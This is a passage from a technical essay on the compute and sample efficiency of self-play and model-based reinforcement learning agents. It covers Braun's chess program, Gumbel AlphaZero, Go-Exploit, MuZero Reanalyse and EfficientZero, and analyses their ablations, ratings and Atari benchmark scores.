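Braun's games averaged about 104 moves, counting each side's moves separately. If AlphaZero's games were as long, AlphaZero ran about 3.7 trillion playouts, 37 times as many as Braun's program, and each used a larger network. By the b × c² formula, AlphaZero's self-play took well over a hundred times as much computation.

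That ratio does not measure a gain in compute efficiency, because the two programs did not reach the same strength. In a 100-game match at one minute per move, AlphaZero won 28 games and lost none against Stockfish 8, one of the strongest chess programs of its day. Braun's program faced a newer version of Stockfish, but that version could examine only a small number of positions before each move. A fair ratio would use the point in AlphaZero's training when it was as strong as Braun's final network, but the two programs have no common rating scale for finding that point.

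### A rating from restricted Stockfish

Braun rated the program against Stockfish 13 with fixed limits on the number of positions (nodes) it could examine per move. An earlier calibration supplies a rating for each limit: 1,700 for 1,000 nodes, 2,700 for 20,000 and 3,230 for 200,000. If the program scores a fraction s of the points against an opponent rated R, its own rating is

R + 400 × log₁₀(s / (1 − s))

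With 100,000 playouts per move, the program won 25 games, drew 56 and lost 19 against the 200,000-node opponent. This score of 0.53 puts it 21 points above the opponent's 3,230, for a headline rating of 3,251. Braun estimates that such a search takes under five seconds on one GPU. The same network was rated 2,925 with 1,000 playouts and only 1,658 with none, which shows that much of the rating comes from search during play.

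The 95 per cent interval, 3,206 to 3,297, accounts only for chance in the 100 games, not for errors in the calibration, which Braun read from a published curve. Ratings measured against two different opponents differed by only four points at 100,000 playouts, but by 128 points at 100 playouts. The scale is specific to this ladder, so the rating of 3,251 cannot be compared with a human rating or with KataGo's Elo. A modern processor core examines 200,000 nodes in a fraction of a second. Braun puts the program about 400 points below the top of the Stockfish 13 scale.

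### KataGo's methods in a different game

The final program keeps several of KataGo's methods: a network that grows during training, global pooling, forced playouts with target pruning, and a prediction of the opponent's reply. Ownership of points has no direct counterpart in chess, so the network predicts the remaining length of the game instead.

Braun tried playout cap randomization but dropped it. A quarter of moves got full searches of 600 playouts, and the rest got quick searches of 150. The quick searches used 43 per cent of all playouts, but their positions did not become main training samples. In KataGo, the same loss is the trade-off for finishing more games. Chess games are about half as long as Go games, their outcomes are often clearer, and Braun's value output was already learning. Extra game results were therefore less useful, and Braun found no evidence that they made up for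 the missing policy targets.

Mixing quick and full searches also left the GPUs partly idle. The program plays many games at once so that it can evaluate up to 320 positions in one batch. In a test with 512 games, once the quick searches had finished, the remaining full searches filled only 86 of the 320 places. The final program instead gives every recorded move the same number of playouts and raises that number in stages during training.

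Braun's explanation is plausible, but the paper reports no games between programs trained with and without quick searches. It shows that the method suited this program poorly, but not that it cannot help in chess.

A second attempt to save compute did visible harm. An earlier version of Braun's program searched the last part of long games less deeply and left those positions out of training. KataGo saves compute in a similar way once a game is nearly decided. In chess, however, a winning side still has to force checkmate, and Braun's program stopped learning how. Between 27 and 32 per cent of games then reached the length limit, and the program had to use its own estimate instead of a result. That estimate often came from a quick search, and the poor labels made the next network worse at finishing games. The program recovered after Braun restored full searches in endgames and made several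 other changes at about the same time.

### Shorter searches

Since search took most of the playing time, Braun also tried varying the amount of search by position. One version trained the network to predict how many playouts each position needed. With about the same average number of playouts, its search results came closer to those of much deeper searches, closing about 23 per cent of the possible gap. However, the programs trained this way were 60 to 100 Elo points weaker. The predictor gave many positions very short searches, whose results could be accurate but differed so little from the network's first guess that the network learned almost nothing from them.

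Another version stopped a search early when more playouts seemed unlikely to help. This skipped about 14 per cent of playouts but shortened the training cycle by only 3 per cent. Half of the processes that play games keep running while the network trains, so most of the skipped work would have happened during training anyway. Braun detected no difference in strength, with a margin of error of about 20 points.

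The saving was smaller than a count of network runs would have predicted. In Braun's timing tests, training would have taken 40 seconds of a cycle of about 113 if it had the GPUs to itself. By the count of network runs, training is only about 2 per cent of the work. The program draws each position about four times for training, which by the usual rule of thumb takes as much computation as 12 network runs, while making the position takes roughly 500 playouts. But playouts had become so fast that the machine could run nearly 30 of them in the time it needed to train on one sample.

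*Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) showed that a short search of only the most probable moves can play worse than the network alone. Suppose three moves are worth 0, 0 and 1, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Sampling a move from these probabilities earns 0.2 on average. A search with two playouts that tries the two most probable moves never finds the good one and earns 0. AlphaZero's root noise sometimes brings in the third move, but it does not guarantee an improvement.

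Their program, Gumbel AlphaZero, draws the moves to search at random. For each move a, it takes a random number g(a) from a Gumbel distribution and adds it to logit(a), the network's raw score for the move before conversion into a probability. The move with the highest sum is then exactly a random draw from the network's policy, and the n highest are n draws without repeats. After searching these moves, the program plays the one with the highest

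g(a) + logit(a) + f(q(a))

Here q(a) is the value the search found and f is any increasing function. Without the last term, the choice would be an ordinary draw from the policy. The last term can change the choice only to a move with a higher value, so the search does at least as well as the network on average, provided the values are correct. In the example, two draws include the good move 49 per cent of the time, so the search's average reward is between 0.2 and 0.49, depending on how heavily f weights the values.

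Longer searches eliminate moves in rounds. With 200 playouts and 16 moves, the program divides the playouts into four rounds and drops the worse half of the moves after each. Gumbel AlphaZero also changes the policy's training target, raising the probability of moves with above-average values and lowering it for the others. AlphaZero instead trains the policy on playout counts, which provide little information when there are few playouts. Gumbel MuZero applies the same changes to MuZero.

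In Go on a 9 × 9 board, MuZero failed to learn with 16 or fewer playouts per move, while Gumbel MuZero learned reliably with two. Generation can therefore take far less computation, g, than it did with AlphaZero's 800 playouts. But with 400 playouts per move in full-size Go and chess, the Gumbel versions only matched or slightly exceeded the originals. These results show that the method makes very short searches usable, but not that it reaches top strength with less total computation.

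Longer searches still seem worthwhile. Wu, Guei and colleagues (2023) found in *MiniZero* that more playouts generally produced stronger programs in 9 × 9 Go and 8 × 8 Othello. They then kept the total fixed but moved most playouts to the end of training. For example, a budget averaging 16 per move can start at two and finish at 200. This gave clearly stronger programs in both games. The result supports the rising playout limit in Braun's program, which uses AlphaZero's search rule.

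Gumbel AlphaZero gives the values of all moves in a position the same weight, even if one comes from a single playout and another from fifty. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (Oren, Vadocz and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that gives less weight to values based on few playouts, which are less reliable. After equal amounts of training in 9 × 9 Go, this version was 108 Elo points stronger than Gumbel AlphaZero, averaged over five runs. The lead grew to 277 points when the network also predicted a value for each move, an addition that made ordinary Gumbel AlphaZero weaker. In chess, the methods were compared only as ways of searching with an already trained network. The new version was the strongest at every search length, but it is not known whether it also speeds up learning in chess.

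### Reusing positions and restarting games

Braun's program allows four training draws for every new position, about as many as KataGo used. Each block of 500 updates, with 2,048 positions per update, therefore needs 256,000 new positions, and training waits until the games supply them. In 90-minute tests, 4, 6.25 and 8 draws per position led to similar strength. Braun chose four to keep the data fresh, but the tests were too short to show which setting is best over a full run. The replay buffer grew from 600,000 positions towards 20 million. Seventy per cent of draws favour positions where the search disagreed strongly with the network's policy, and the rest are uniform.

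The choice of starting positions also matters. About half of the games begin after up to eight random moves, and the other half begin from positions in earlier games. These earlier positions must be undecided and have two or three promising moves, and the program starts the new game with one of those moves that it has not yet tried. This kind of restart comes from Go-Exploit, which *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (Trudeau and Bowling, 2023) tested in Connect Four and 9 × 9 Go.

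Go-Exploit keeps an archive of positions and starts most of its games from one picked at random. Some versions archive positions that occurred in games, and others archive positions that appeared only in the search. Games that start in the middle are shorter, so the same number of positions yields more game results. In 9 × 9 Go, Go-Exploit finished about 147 games in each training step, compared with 75 for AlphaZero. Its training data also included more distinct positions from late in the game. Its value output became more accurate than AlphaZero's even for games played from the start, the only kind AlphaZero trained on.

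In Go, the four versions of Go-Exploit won 75 to 80 per cent of their games against AlphaZero a third of the way through training and 64 to 67 per cent at the end. In Connect Four the advantage was smaller, with final win rates of 59 to 64 per cent. Each position takes the same amount of search wherever the game began, so learning more from each position also saves computation. The versions that archive search positions are an exception, because they play additional games to fill the archive.

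KataGo also varies its starting positions, by playing the first moves directly from the policy output and occasionally branching off from a game. Trudeau and Bowling added this scheme to AlphaZero in Connect Four, and it helped slightly, but much less than Go-Exploit did. Adding either KataGo's forced playouts or its randomised playout caps to Go-Exploit improved learning further, and adding both along with branching worked best.

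Randomised caps succeeded in Connect Four, which complicates Braun's explanation for their failure in chess. A Connect Four game has at most 42 moves, so short games alone do not make the method useless. But Trudeau and Bowling measured progress per training step, and each step follows a fixed number of new samples. If the quick moves went unrecorded, as in KataGo, each step also required playing more moves. The method could then improve sample efficiency in Connect Four without saving computation, and its success there would not conflict with its failure in chess.

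Go-Exploit's early lead may also fade. In *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero*, Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained it for longer and found that it finished about 20 Elo points below AlphaZero in 9 × 9 Go and 38 below in Hex, a connection game, but 20 above in Othello. Against outside programs it did at least as well as AlphaZero in all three games, so the evidence that it falls behind is weak. Their explanation for the fading lead is that a weak program can learn from most randomly chosen old positions, while a stronger one has already mastered most of them.

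Tsai and colleagues therefore restart from positions that the program has misjudged. Their measure, regret, is the squared difference between the search's values and the final result, averaged from that position to the end of the game. An extra network output learns to rank positions by regret, so the program can also restart from positions that appeared only in the search. The resulting programs finished 70 to 84 Elo points above AlphaZero. With the small network used in these tests, the extra outputs made each round of training in Go 25 per cent slower, so the advantage for equal computation is smaller. With a 15-block network, the slowdown was only 3 per cent. The method raised the win rate of a well-trained 15-block network against KataGo in 9 × 9 Go from 69 to 78 per cent, while the same amount of further training with AlphaZero or Go-Exploit made no clear difference.

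Braun's archive has a similar aim. It favours positions where the search changed the network's value estimate most, a change the program can calculate before the game ends. But Braun did not test restarts separately, so their contribution in chess is unknown.

### Faster network runs

Making each network run faster can also lower g, without changing what the agent learns from. Braun's program does most of its self-play calculations with eight-bit integers instead of longer floating-point numbers. When a finished network was simply rounded, it agreed with the original on the best move in only 13 to 26 per cent of positions, so Braun had to change the blocks to keep their internal values small and imitate the rounding during training. Eight-bit arithmetic then increased throughput by 14 per cent for the smaller network and 39 per cent for the larger one.

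These tests also show that b × c² is an imperfect measure of computation. A 12-block network with 112 channels does less arithmetic than one with 128, but it evaluated 7 per cent fewer positions per second. Increasing the channels from 128 to 136 cut speed by 42 per cent, although the formula predicts a fall of only 11 per cent. GPUs handle some network sizes much more efficiently than others, so an estimate based on arithmetic can differ considerably from the actual cost of running the program.

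Braun judged several other ideas mainly by such local measures, without a separate test of their effect on playing strength.

| Idea | Local result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Score moves by pairs of squares | Lower prediction error with a tenth of the parameters in that part of the network | Kept |
| Share search results between different move orders | Under 0.2 per cent of network runs saved; search 8 per cent slower | Dropped |
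| Store network outputs for reuse | About 1 per cent reused; the program ran slightly faster without it | Dropped |
| Replace convolution with attention, as in transformers | Slightly lower prediction error; about a third of the speed | Dropped |

KataGo adopted the second idea for Go, but chess positions that look the same often differ in castling rights or in the move count for the fifty-move draw rule. But the network in Braun's test was untrained, and a trained one might reach the same position by different routes more often.

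Training loss was an unreliable guide to strength. At one stage the program switched to a larger network as soon as that network's loss was low enough. The larger network had a lower loss because it had trained for longer on the same data, but it was about 270 Elo points weaker than the one it replaced. A new network of a different size must now play at least roughly as well as the current one in two consecutive matches before replacing it.

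### What caused the result

Braun's results, unlike Wu's for KataGo, cannot show how much each technique contributed. Most of his comparisons used a single run, a short continuation or a fixed set of stored positions, and he introduced several changes at once. Moving to a larger network, for example, also changed the speed of self-play and the data available for later training. The rating therefore reflects the whole recipe, and does not show which of restarts, eight-bit arithmetic and the growing network mattered most.

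The $43.20 covers only the final run. Braun compares that run with four other training campaigns and also ran many smaller experiments, but he gives no total cost for that development work.

The efficiency also holds only over a limited range of strength. In a later continuation of training, Braun measured the program's rating 28 times over nine hours, with 64 playouts per move. The average rating was three points higher in the second half of the measurements than in the first. A continuation with a larger network caught up with the original but did not clearly pass it. Braun suggests trying still larger networks, longer searches in self-play, sampling each position fewer times for training, and a larger replay buffer. The first three would require more computation for each training update.

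## MuZero Reanalyse: fewer game frames for the same computation

KataGo and Braun's chess program both train on each recorded position about four times, reusing the stored search result each time. The network has usually improved by the later uses, so a new search of the same position would give a better training target. MuZero Reanalyse runs that new search. On Atari games, it trained for 12 hours and made the same number of updates as standard MuZero did in that time, but used a hundredth of the game frames. Its median score was a little over a third of MuZero's, though still far above human level.

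### Searching without the rules

AlphaZero's search needs the rules of the game, because each playout tries moves that nobody has made and the program has to know which position would follow. An Atari agent sees only the screen. MuZero therefore learns to predict the consequences of its actions, with a network that has three parts:

s⁰ = representation(o₁, …, o_t)

rᵏ, sᵏ = dynamics(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

**p**ᵏ, vᵏ = prediction(sᵏ)

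The representation function turns the observations o up to time t into a hidden state s⁰, a block of numbers representing the current situation. In Atari, its input is the last 32 frames and the actions that led to them. The superscript k counts imagined steps from the present. The dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible action aᵏ, and predicts the immediate reward rᵏ and the next hidden state sᵏ. The prediction function estimates the policy **p**ᵏ and the value vᵏ of a hidden state, as AlphaZero's network does for a board position.

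The search starts from s⁰ and scores moves much as AlphaZero's does. When a playout reaches the edge of the tree, MuZero runs the dynamics and prediction functions once each and adds the new hidden state, so a playout takes about as much computation as in AlphaZero. Atari rewards arrive throughout the game, and the search adds up the predicted rewards along each path. It also rescales the values to between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest values in the tree so far. Without this step, the values in a game that awards thousands of points would far outweigh the network's move probabilities in the scoring rule.

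To train, MuZero draws a stored stretch of play and runs the dynamics function through the next K = 5 actions that the agent actually took. It then compares the predictions at each step with the record:

l = Σₖ [ lʳ(u_{t+k}, rᵏ) + lᵛ(z_{t+k}, vᵏ) + lᵖ(**π**_{t+k}, **p**ᵏ) ] + c‖θ‖²

The sum runs from k = 0 to K, and lʳ, lᵛ and lᵖ measure the errors in the reward, the value and the policy. The recorded reward is u, the value target is z, and **π** is the distribution that the search produced at that step. The last term is the same as in AlphaZero's loss. In a board game, z is the final result. In Atari it is

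z_t = u_{t+1} + γu_{t+2} + … + γⁿ⁻¹u_{t+n} + γⁿν_{t+n}

This is the usual sum of recorded rewards and a final estimate, with n = 10 in the standard version. The estimate, ν, is the value the search found for the state reached after n steps. The discount, γ = 0.997, makes later rewards count slightly less.

Under this loss, MuZero's hidden state needs only the information that helps to predict rewards, values and policies, so it doesn't have to reproduce the screen. SimPLe, by contrast, had to predict whole video frames, including details that make no difference to play.

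In Go, Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero slightly exceeded AlphaZero despite using 16 blocks per evaluation instead of 20. In Atari, its median human-normalised score over 57 games was 2,041 per cent. The median game was River Raid, where MuZero averaged 323,417 points and the human reference player 17,118.

Another experiment, on the game Ms. Pac-Man, tested how much the search contributes to learning. It replaced the search targets with Q-learning, which trains a network to predict the value of each action from recorded rewards and its own estimates for later states. With the same network size and amount of training, this version learned more slowly and finished with a much lower score. Search results are therefore valuable training targets, and MuZero can produce a new one for any stored state.

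### Searching stored states again

Because the search takes place entirely inside the network, it can start from stored observations without returning the game to that point. The MuZero paper introduces Reanalyse only briefly. *Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Hubert and colleagues, 2021) develops it into a method for any amount of data. For a stored state, the program goes through four steps:

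1. It runs the representation function on the stored observations, with the current weights, to get a new hidden state.
2. It runs a normal search from that hidden state, with 50 playouts in Atari.
3. It takes the playout counts as the new policy target, and recalculates the value target from the recorded rewards and an up-to-date estimate of the value after them.
4. It trains the network on these targets.

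The agent makes no moves in the game during this process, and the recorded actions and rewards do not change. When the network has improved further, the program can search the same state again to get even better targets.

Plain replay also uses a state many times, but always with the same targets. Suppose an early search gave 70 per cent of its playouts to moving left, and the improved network would now give 80 per cent to moving right. Replay would keep training the policy towards the left move, while Reanalyse would replace the target. Reanalyse takes more computation, because each new target requires another 50 playouts, whereas drawing the state again from the replay buffer requires only a training update. All the experiments in the 2021 paper combined the two methods.

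Reanalyse needs no change to the training process. The machines that play games spend part of their time searching stored states instead. The fraction of targets that come from stored states can be set anywhere from 0 per cent, where every search chooses a real move, to 100 per cent, where the agent never plays.

### Which targets go out of date

Running a new search from a stored state removes most of the off-policy problem for the policy target, because the search considers all the actions available in that state and recommends one for the current agent, whatever the old agent did there. The reward target doesn't have this problem, since the reward depends only on the state and the action. But if the old agent never tried an action in some kind of state, the network has no example of the reward for that action there.

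The value target still depends on the old agent's choices. Suppose n = 5 and the old agent moved left, collected nothing for five steps and reached a state worth 10 points. The current agent would move right, collect 5 points at once and reach a state worth 12 after five steps. A new search can compare both moves and favour moving right, but the value target still follows the recorded path. It comes to 0.997⁵ × 10, or about 9.9, while the current policy's true value is 5 + 0.997⁵ × 12, or about 16.8. A better network can correct the estimated value of the state at the end of the recorded path but can't change the path itself.

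One way to avoid this error is to ignore the recorded rewards and train the value output on the value the new search finds. Schrittwieser and colleagues tried this with only 20 million frames per game, where nearly all the targets came from stored states and the error should have been largest. The median score was 115 per cent, compared with 127 per cent for targets that included five recorded rewards. They suggest that relying on the network's own estimates too early does more harm than using rewards from an old policy. EfficientZero later kept the recorded rewards but corrected for stale data.

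The policy target has its own weakness, because the search depends on a learned model. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained 80 agents on two simple control tasks and the Atari game Breakout. They compared the rewards each model predicted for a sequence of actions with the actual rewards. The predictions were less accurate for sequences the agent was less likely to take. In the two control tasks, models from early in training also gave inaccurate estimates of how well the same agent's later policies would perform.

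He and colleagues then ran searches in which all actions started with equal probability and the values came from random play inside the model. These searches failed completely in Breakout and in one of the control tasks. MuZero's normal search works better partly because the policy output steers it towards familiar actions, where the model is more accurate. Searching an old state again can therefore improve the agent's choice among actions it has some experience with, but it probably won't find a strategy very different from the recorded play.

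Search also helps less in Atari than in board games. In Go, a trained MuZero benefited as much from searches 100 times longer than those in training as AlphaZero did using the real rules. In Atari, scores rose only slightly with longer searches and stopped improving at about 100 playouts, which Schrittwieser and colleagues tentatively attributed to a less accurate model. *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, which converts hidden states back into images, supports this explanation by showing that the model's predictions over several steps stay closer to real play in board games than in Atari.

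### A hundredth of the frames

The MuZero paper compares the two versions with earlier agents that have no learned model. A dash means that the paper gives no figure.

| Agent | Frames per game | Median score | Mean score | Training time | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | 20 billion | 2,041% | 4,999% | 12 hours | 1 million |
| MuZero Reanalyse | 200 million | 731% | 2,169% | 12 hours | 1 million |
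| R2D2 | 37.5 billion | 1,921% | 4,025% | 5 days | 2.16 million |
| LASER | 200 million | 431% | – | – | – |
| Rainbow | 200 million | 231% | – | 10 days | – |

Repeated search was not the only difference between the two MuZero versions. Schrittwieser and colleagues used new searches for the policy target in 80 per cent of updates, and they changed several other settings:

| Setting | MuZero | MuZero Reanalyse |
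|---|---|---|
| Training draws per state | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| Weight of the value loss | 1 | 0.25 |
| Recorded rewards in the value target (n) | 10 | 5 |
| Estimate at the end of the value target | stored search value | value from a recent copy of the network |

The lower weight on the value loss helps prevent overfitting, which becomes more likely when the network sees the same states many times. With a smaller n, fewer of the old policy's rewards enter the target.

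The hundredfold reduction in frames seems to come from two of these changes. Drawing 2.0 samples per state instead of 0.1 accounts for a factor of 20. If the count of states includes those searched again, the remaining factor of five comes from taking only a fifth of the states from new play. Ordinary replay therefore contributed more to the reduction than repeated search did, although repeated search may have made so much replay useful. The paper includes no run with the new settings but without repeated search, so the size of each effect is unknown.

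The total computation is also uncertain, because Schrittwieser and colleagues do not report how many searches each version ran. Both versions trained for 12 hours and made a million updates. Reanalyse may have needed fewer searches, since it used each result more often. Its total computation was probably no higher than MuZero's and could have been lower.

Comparing medians makes the loss from using fewer frames look larger than it was, because much of the difference between them lies far above human level. The 2021 paper lists scores for each game from an almost identical result with 200 million frames, whose median was 742 per cent. In that result, Reanalyse beat the human reference player in 48 of the 57 games, compared with 51 for MuZero with 20 billion frames. In Pong and Boxing, which have a maximum score, both versions were nearly perfect. In Alien, which has no maximum within reach,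 MuZero scored 741,813, Reanalyse 84,300 and the human 7,128.

In a few games, however, Reanalyse learned almost nothing. It scored 0 in Enduro, where MuZero scored 2,382, and less than one point in Zaxxon, where MuZero scored over 700,000. In Gravitar, by contrast, Reanalyse scored nearly twice as much as MuZero.

Single-game comparisons like these are unreliable because results vary between runs of the same program. In ten runs of MuZero on Q*bert, Schrittwieser and colleagues found a mean score of 237,394 with a standard deviation of 193,266. In Ms. Pac-Man, the standard deviation was only about 7 per cent of the mean.

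### The same number of searches at three data budgets

The 2021 paper provides a cleaner test because Schrittwieser and colleagues kept the numbers of updates and searches constant and changed only the share of targets that came from stored states.

| Share from stored states | Frames per game | Searches per recorded step | Median score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 billion | 2 | 1,332% | 4,094% |
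| 95% | 200 million | 20 | 1,006% | 2,856% |
| 99.5% | 20 million | 200 | 127% | 451% |

The searches per recorded step can be calculated from the other columns. In the last row, 20 million frames of new play supplied 0.5 per cent of the targets, so the total was 20 million / 0.005, or 4 billion frames' worth of targets. The other two rows give the same total. At four frames per step, each run therefore involved a billion searches. In the last row, these were spread over five million recorded steps, which is 200 searches per step.

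Each run also made a million updates with batches of 1,024, so it used about one training sample for every search. In the run with 20 million frames, each recorded step was sampled about 200 times on average, with roughly 200 successive versions of its targets, whereas plain replay would have reused the same targets every time.

The first tenfold cut in frames lowered the median score by about a quarter, and the second lowered it by seven eighths. Chance could explain part of the first drop but is very unlikely to explain the second. At 20 million frames, or about 93 hours of play, the median was still slightly above human level, but many more searches per step could not make up for having so few frames.

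In the equation C = D × (g + σu), the number of samples D fell from 500 million steps to 5 million between the first row and the last. The updates-to-data ratio σ rose from one update per 500 steps to one per five. Each update also involved 995 searches of stored states instead of 500, which raised u. Together, these changes left C about the same.

Saving samples did not save computation here because search accounts for nearly all the computation needed to produce a sample. Searching a stored state again takes as much computation as choosing a new move, but a new move also produces a reward and a state that the agent may never have seen. When the game takes almost no computation to run, a new step is therefore usually the better use of a search, which is consistent with scores rising as the number of frames increases. None of the three rows is a run without repeated search, so they don't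 show whether a small amount is better than none.

The run with 2 billion frames was probably also the most compute-efficient of the three. Its final score was well above 1,006 per cent, so it may have passed 1,006 per cent before using all its computation. The final scores do not show how much earlier this happened, because each run lowered its learning rate to zero by the end, and lowering the learning rate quickly raises a network's strength, as it did in KataGo.

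These runs also used much less hardware than the original MuZero. Each game took 12 hours on eight chips for training and four for playing and searching, or about a week on a single V100. MuZero also used eight chips of the same generation for training, but 32 for playing and searching. The new runs did a billion searches, compared with the five billion MuZero needed to choose its moves, and their dynamics function had 10 blocks instead of 16. Together these differences reduce the search work by a factor of eight, which roughly accounts for the drop from 32 chips to four.

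The new program used 200 million frames, a hundredth as many as MuZero, and 30 per cent of MuZero's chip time. It reached only about half of MuZero's median score, so the comparison doesn't measure a gain in sample or compute efficiency. It does show that Reanalyse can keep the computation for search low while the agent learns from far less play.

The improvement from 731 to 1,006 per cent at 200 million frames depended on more than a higher share of stored states. The 2021 program also had a revised network design and a different method of adjusting the weights, and without these two changes it scored 693 per cent. That version also played under slightly harder conditions, in which the game replaced a quarter of the agent's actions with its previous action.

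### Learning from recordings alone

When all the targets come from stored states, the agent learns without playing. Schrittwieser and colleagues call this version MuZero Unplugged. They trained it on recordings of an earlier agent, DQN, playing 46 Atari games for 200 million frames each.

MuZero Unplugged's median score was 265 per cent, where 100 per cent is the score of the DQN agent that made the recordings, rather than a human's score. It matched or beat that agent in 44 of the 46 games. A version that only imitated the recorded actions scored 54 per cent, and the best competing method for learning from recordings scored 156 per cent. Part of the advantage came from search during play, since the median fell to 203 per cent when the trained agent chose its moves from the policy output alone.

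MuZero Unplugged collects no new samples, but it must still search the recorded states to produce its targets, and DQN had already used computation to make the recordings. It also scored poorly in some games when it had few recordings. With 2 million frames of Pong, five times the Atari 100k budget, it scored −16.2, close to losing every point. CQL, which is designed to give low value estimates to unfamiliar actions, scored 19.3 from the same number of frames. MuZero Unplugged did better in Asterix, scoring 27,220 points to CQL's 592.

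## EfficientZero: human-level Atari from two hours of play

Atari 100k limits training to 400,000 frames per game, a fiftieth of the smallest budget in the 2021 Reanalyse experiments. Ye and colleagues trained their own implementation of MuZero Reanalyse within this limit, and its median score over the 26 games was 22.7 per cent of the human level. After they made three main changes, the median was 109.0 per cent. The resulting program, EfficientZero, was the first to beat the human reference players in both mean and median score after two hours of play.

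Each change addresses a flaw in MuZero that matters little when data are plentiful. Its model of the game gets too little training signal. The model also has to predict the exact step on which each reward will arrive, which is often impossible. The value targets include rewards that an older, weaker policy collected.

### Learning from the next screen

MuZero trains its dynamics function only through errors in predicted rewards, values and policies. In many games nearly all rewards are zero, and early in training the value and policy targets come from a network that has barely been trained. The explanatory essay *EfficientZero: How It Works* points out that MuZero cannot begin to learn until its rewards start to vary.

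However, every recorded step also includes the screen that followed. The representation function turns that screen into a hidden state, s_{t+1}. The dynamics function predicts the same state, ŝ_{t+1}, from the previous hidden state and the action. If the model is accurate, the two should match. EfficientZero's hidden state has 2,304 numbers (64 channels on a 6 × 6 grid), so comparing the two versions provides much more information than a single reward.

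The self-supervised consistency loss makes this comparison:

l_sim = −cos( sg[P₁(s_{t+1})], P₂(P₁(ŝ_{t+1})) )

P₁ and P₂ are small networks that transform the states before the comparison. The cosine similarity, cos, is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, so a lower loss means a better match. The stop-gradient operation, sg, makes training treat the true next state as a fixed target and adjust only the prediction. Without it, the network could reduce the loss by giving every screen the same hidden state. This arrangement comes from SimSiam, a method for learning image features without labels. SPR, an earlier Atari agent that does not search, used a similar loss.

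EfficientZero applies the consistency loss to five consecutive predicted steps and weights it at 2, compared with 1 for the policy loss and 0.25 for the value loss. To see what the loss changed, Ye and colleagues froze two trained networks, one trained with it and one without, and trained a decoder to reconstruct screens from their hidden states. The decoder produced good images from both networks' states for the current screen. From predicted future states, it recovered the basic picture only for the network trained with the consistency loss.

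The change partly reverses MuZero's design, which lets the hidden state leave out anything irrelevant to reward. *EfficientZero: How It Works* finds it puzzling that the new loss helps so much, since it could make the network waste capacity on irrelevant details. The loss probably helps anyway because the network had capacity to spare. EfficientZero's dynamics function has one block of 64 channels, while MuZero's has 16 blocks of 256, and Ye and colleagues found that the smaller network did no harm with so little data.

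### Predicting a sum of rewards

When MuZero's search evaluates an action, it adds up the predicted rewards along a path and the value of the state at the end:

Q = r¹ + γr² + … + γᵏ⁻¹rᵏ + γᵏvᵏ

MuZero predicts each reward r separately. Suppose the ball in Pong is heading past the agent's paddle. The agent will clearly lose a point if it doesn't move, but the exact step is hard to tell from one screen. If the model predicts the loss on the third step but it comes on the fourth, two of its reward predictions are wrong, although their sum over five steps is almost exactly right. Errors in the predicted states also accumulate over successive steps, which makes the timing even harder to predict.

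The search needs only the sum, so EfficientZero predicts that directly. Ye and colleagues call everything before the last term in the equation the value prefix:

value prefix = f(s_t, ŝ_{t+1}, …, ŝ_{t+k−1})

The function f is an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a memory of earlier items. It outputs the total so far after each predicted state, and training corrects this output at every step. In the Pong example, the total is wrong after the third step but right again after the fourth.

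To test this separately from the rest of the agent, Ye and colleagues recorded 100,000 steps of Pong from a half-trained agent and split them into training and validation data. A network that predicted individual rewards had a lower error on the training data than one that predicted the value prefix, but a much larger error on the validation data after five predicted steps. It had apparently memorised when points were lost in the training games, which helped little in other games.

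### Shorter targets for older data

The third change corrects the value target, which in MuZero Reanalyse contains five recorded rewards however old they are. EfficientZero uses fewer rewards as the data age:

z_t = u_{t+1} + γu_{t+2} + … + γˡ⁻¹u_{t+l} + γˡν_{t+l}

l = k − ⌊age / (τ × T)⌋, but at least 1

Here k = 5, τ = 0.3 and T = 100,000, and the age is the number of updates since the agent recorded the step. The brackets mean rounding down, so the target loses one recorded reward for every 30,000 updates. It still includes five recorded rewards at an age of 20,000 updates, but two at 100,000.

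A shorter target depends more on the value estimate ν at its end, so ν needs to be accurate. To compute ν, EfficientZero runs a new 50-playout search from the state at step t + l with the current network and takes the average value at the root. Reanalyse already searches stored states to compute new policy targets, so this second search about doubles the work.

In the Up'n Down tests described earlier, the correction reduced the average error from 0.657 to 0.569 for the oldest experience and from 0.441 to 0.397 for the newest. Old data remained considerably less accurate. The correction cannot remove the old policy's first few actions, because the target has to begin with what actually happened.

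Most of the benefit seems to come from the shorter targets, which require no extra computation. Ye and colleagues removed each part separately in eight games. Without the shortening, the score fell from 15,269 to 7,945 in Q\*bert and from 10,238 to 4,772 in Up'n Down. Without the new searches, the scores fell only to 14,738 and 9,926. The searches mattered more in Pong and Seaquest. However, a programmer commenting in OpenDILab's *Source code for lzero.mcts.buffer.game_buffer_muzero*, a separate implementation, also described their benefit as limited and noted that they need many more GPU processes.

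### Scores on the 26 games

The table gives human-normalised scores in per cent. The three indented rows are EfficientZero with one change removed.

| Agent | Frames per game | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPLe | 400,000 | 44.3 | 14.4 |
| MuZero Reanalyse, as reimplemented | 400,000 | 56.2 | 22.7 |
| SPR | 400,000 | 70.4 | 41.5 |
| EfficientZero | 400,000 | 194.3 | 109.0 |
| – without consistency loss | 400,000 | 88.1 | 34.0 |
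| – without value prefix | 400,000 | 148.2 | 55.2 |
| – without off-policy correction | 400,000 | 147.5 | 83.6 |
| DQN | 200 million | 220 | 95.9 |

Some accounts give EfficientZero a median of 116 per cent, which comes from an earlier set of results.

DQN, DeepMind's first successful Atari agent, had a slightly higher mean score and a slightly lower median than EfficientZero after 500 times as many frames. The claim that EfficientZero needs 500 times less data comes from this comparison. The ratio measures progress since DQN, which was not designed to save frames, and it would be smaller if DQN had come close to its final scores well before the end of its run. EfficientZero also scored much higher than SPR, the best earlier agent at 400,000 frames, but the table doesn't show how many frames SPR would need to match it.

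The consistency loss contributed most. Removing it lowered the mean by 106 points, while removing either of the other two changes lowered it by about 46. These three drops add up to 199 points, but the complete program is only 138 points better than MuZero Reanalyse. The changes therefore seem to help each other, which is plausible because, for example, a search for better value targets helps more when the model it uses is accurate.

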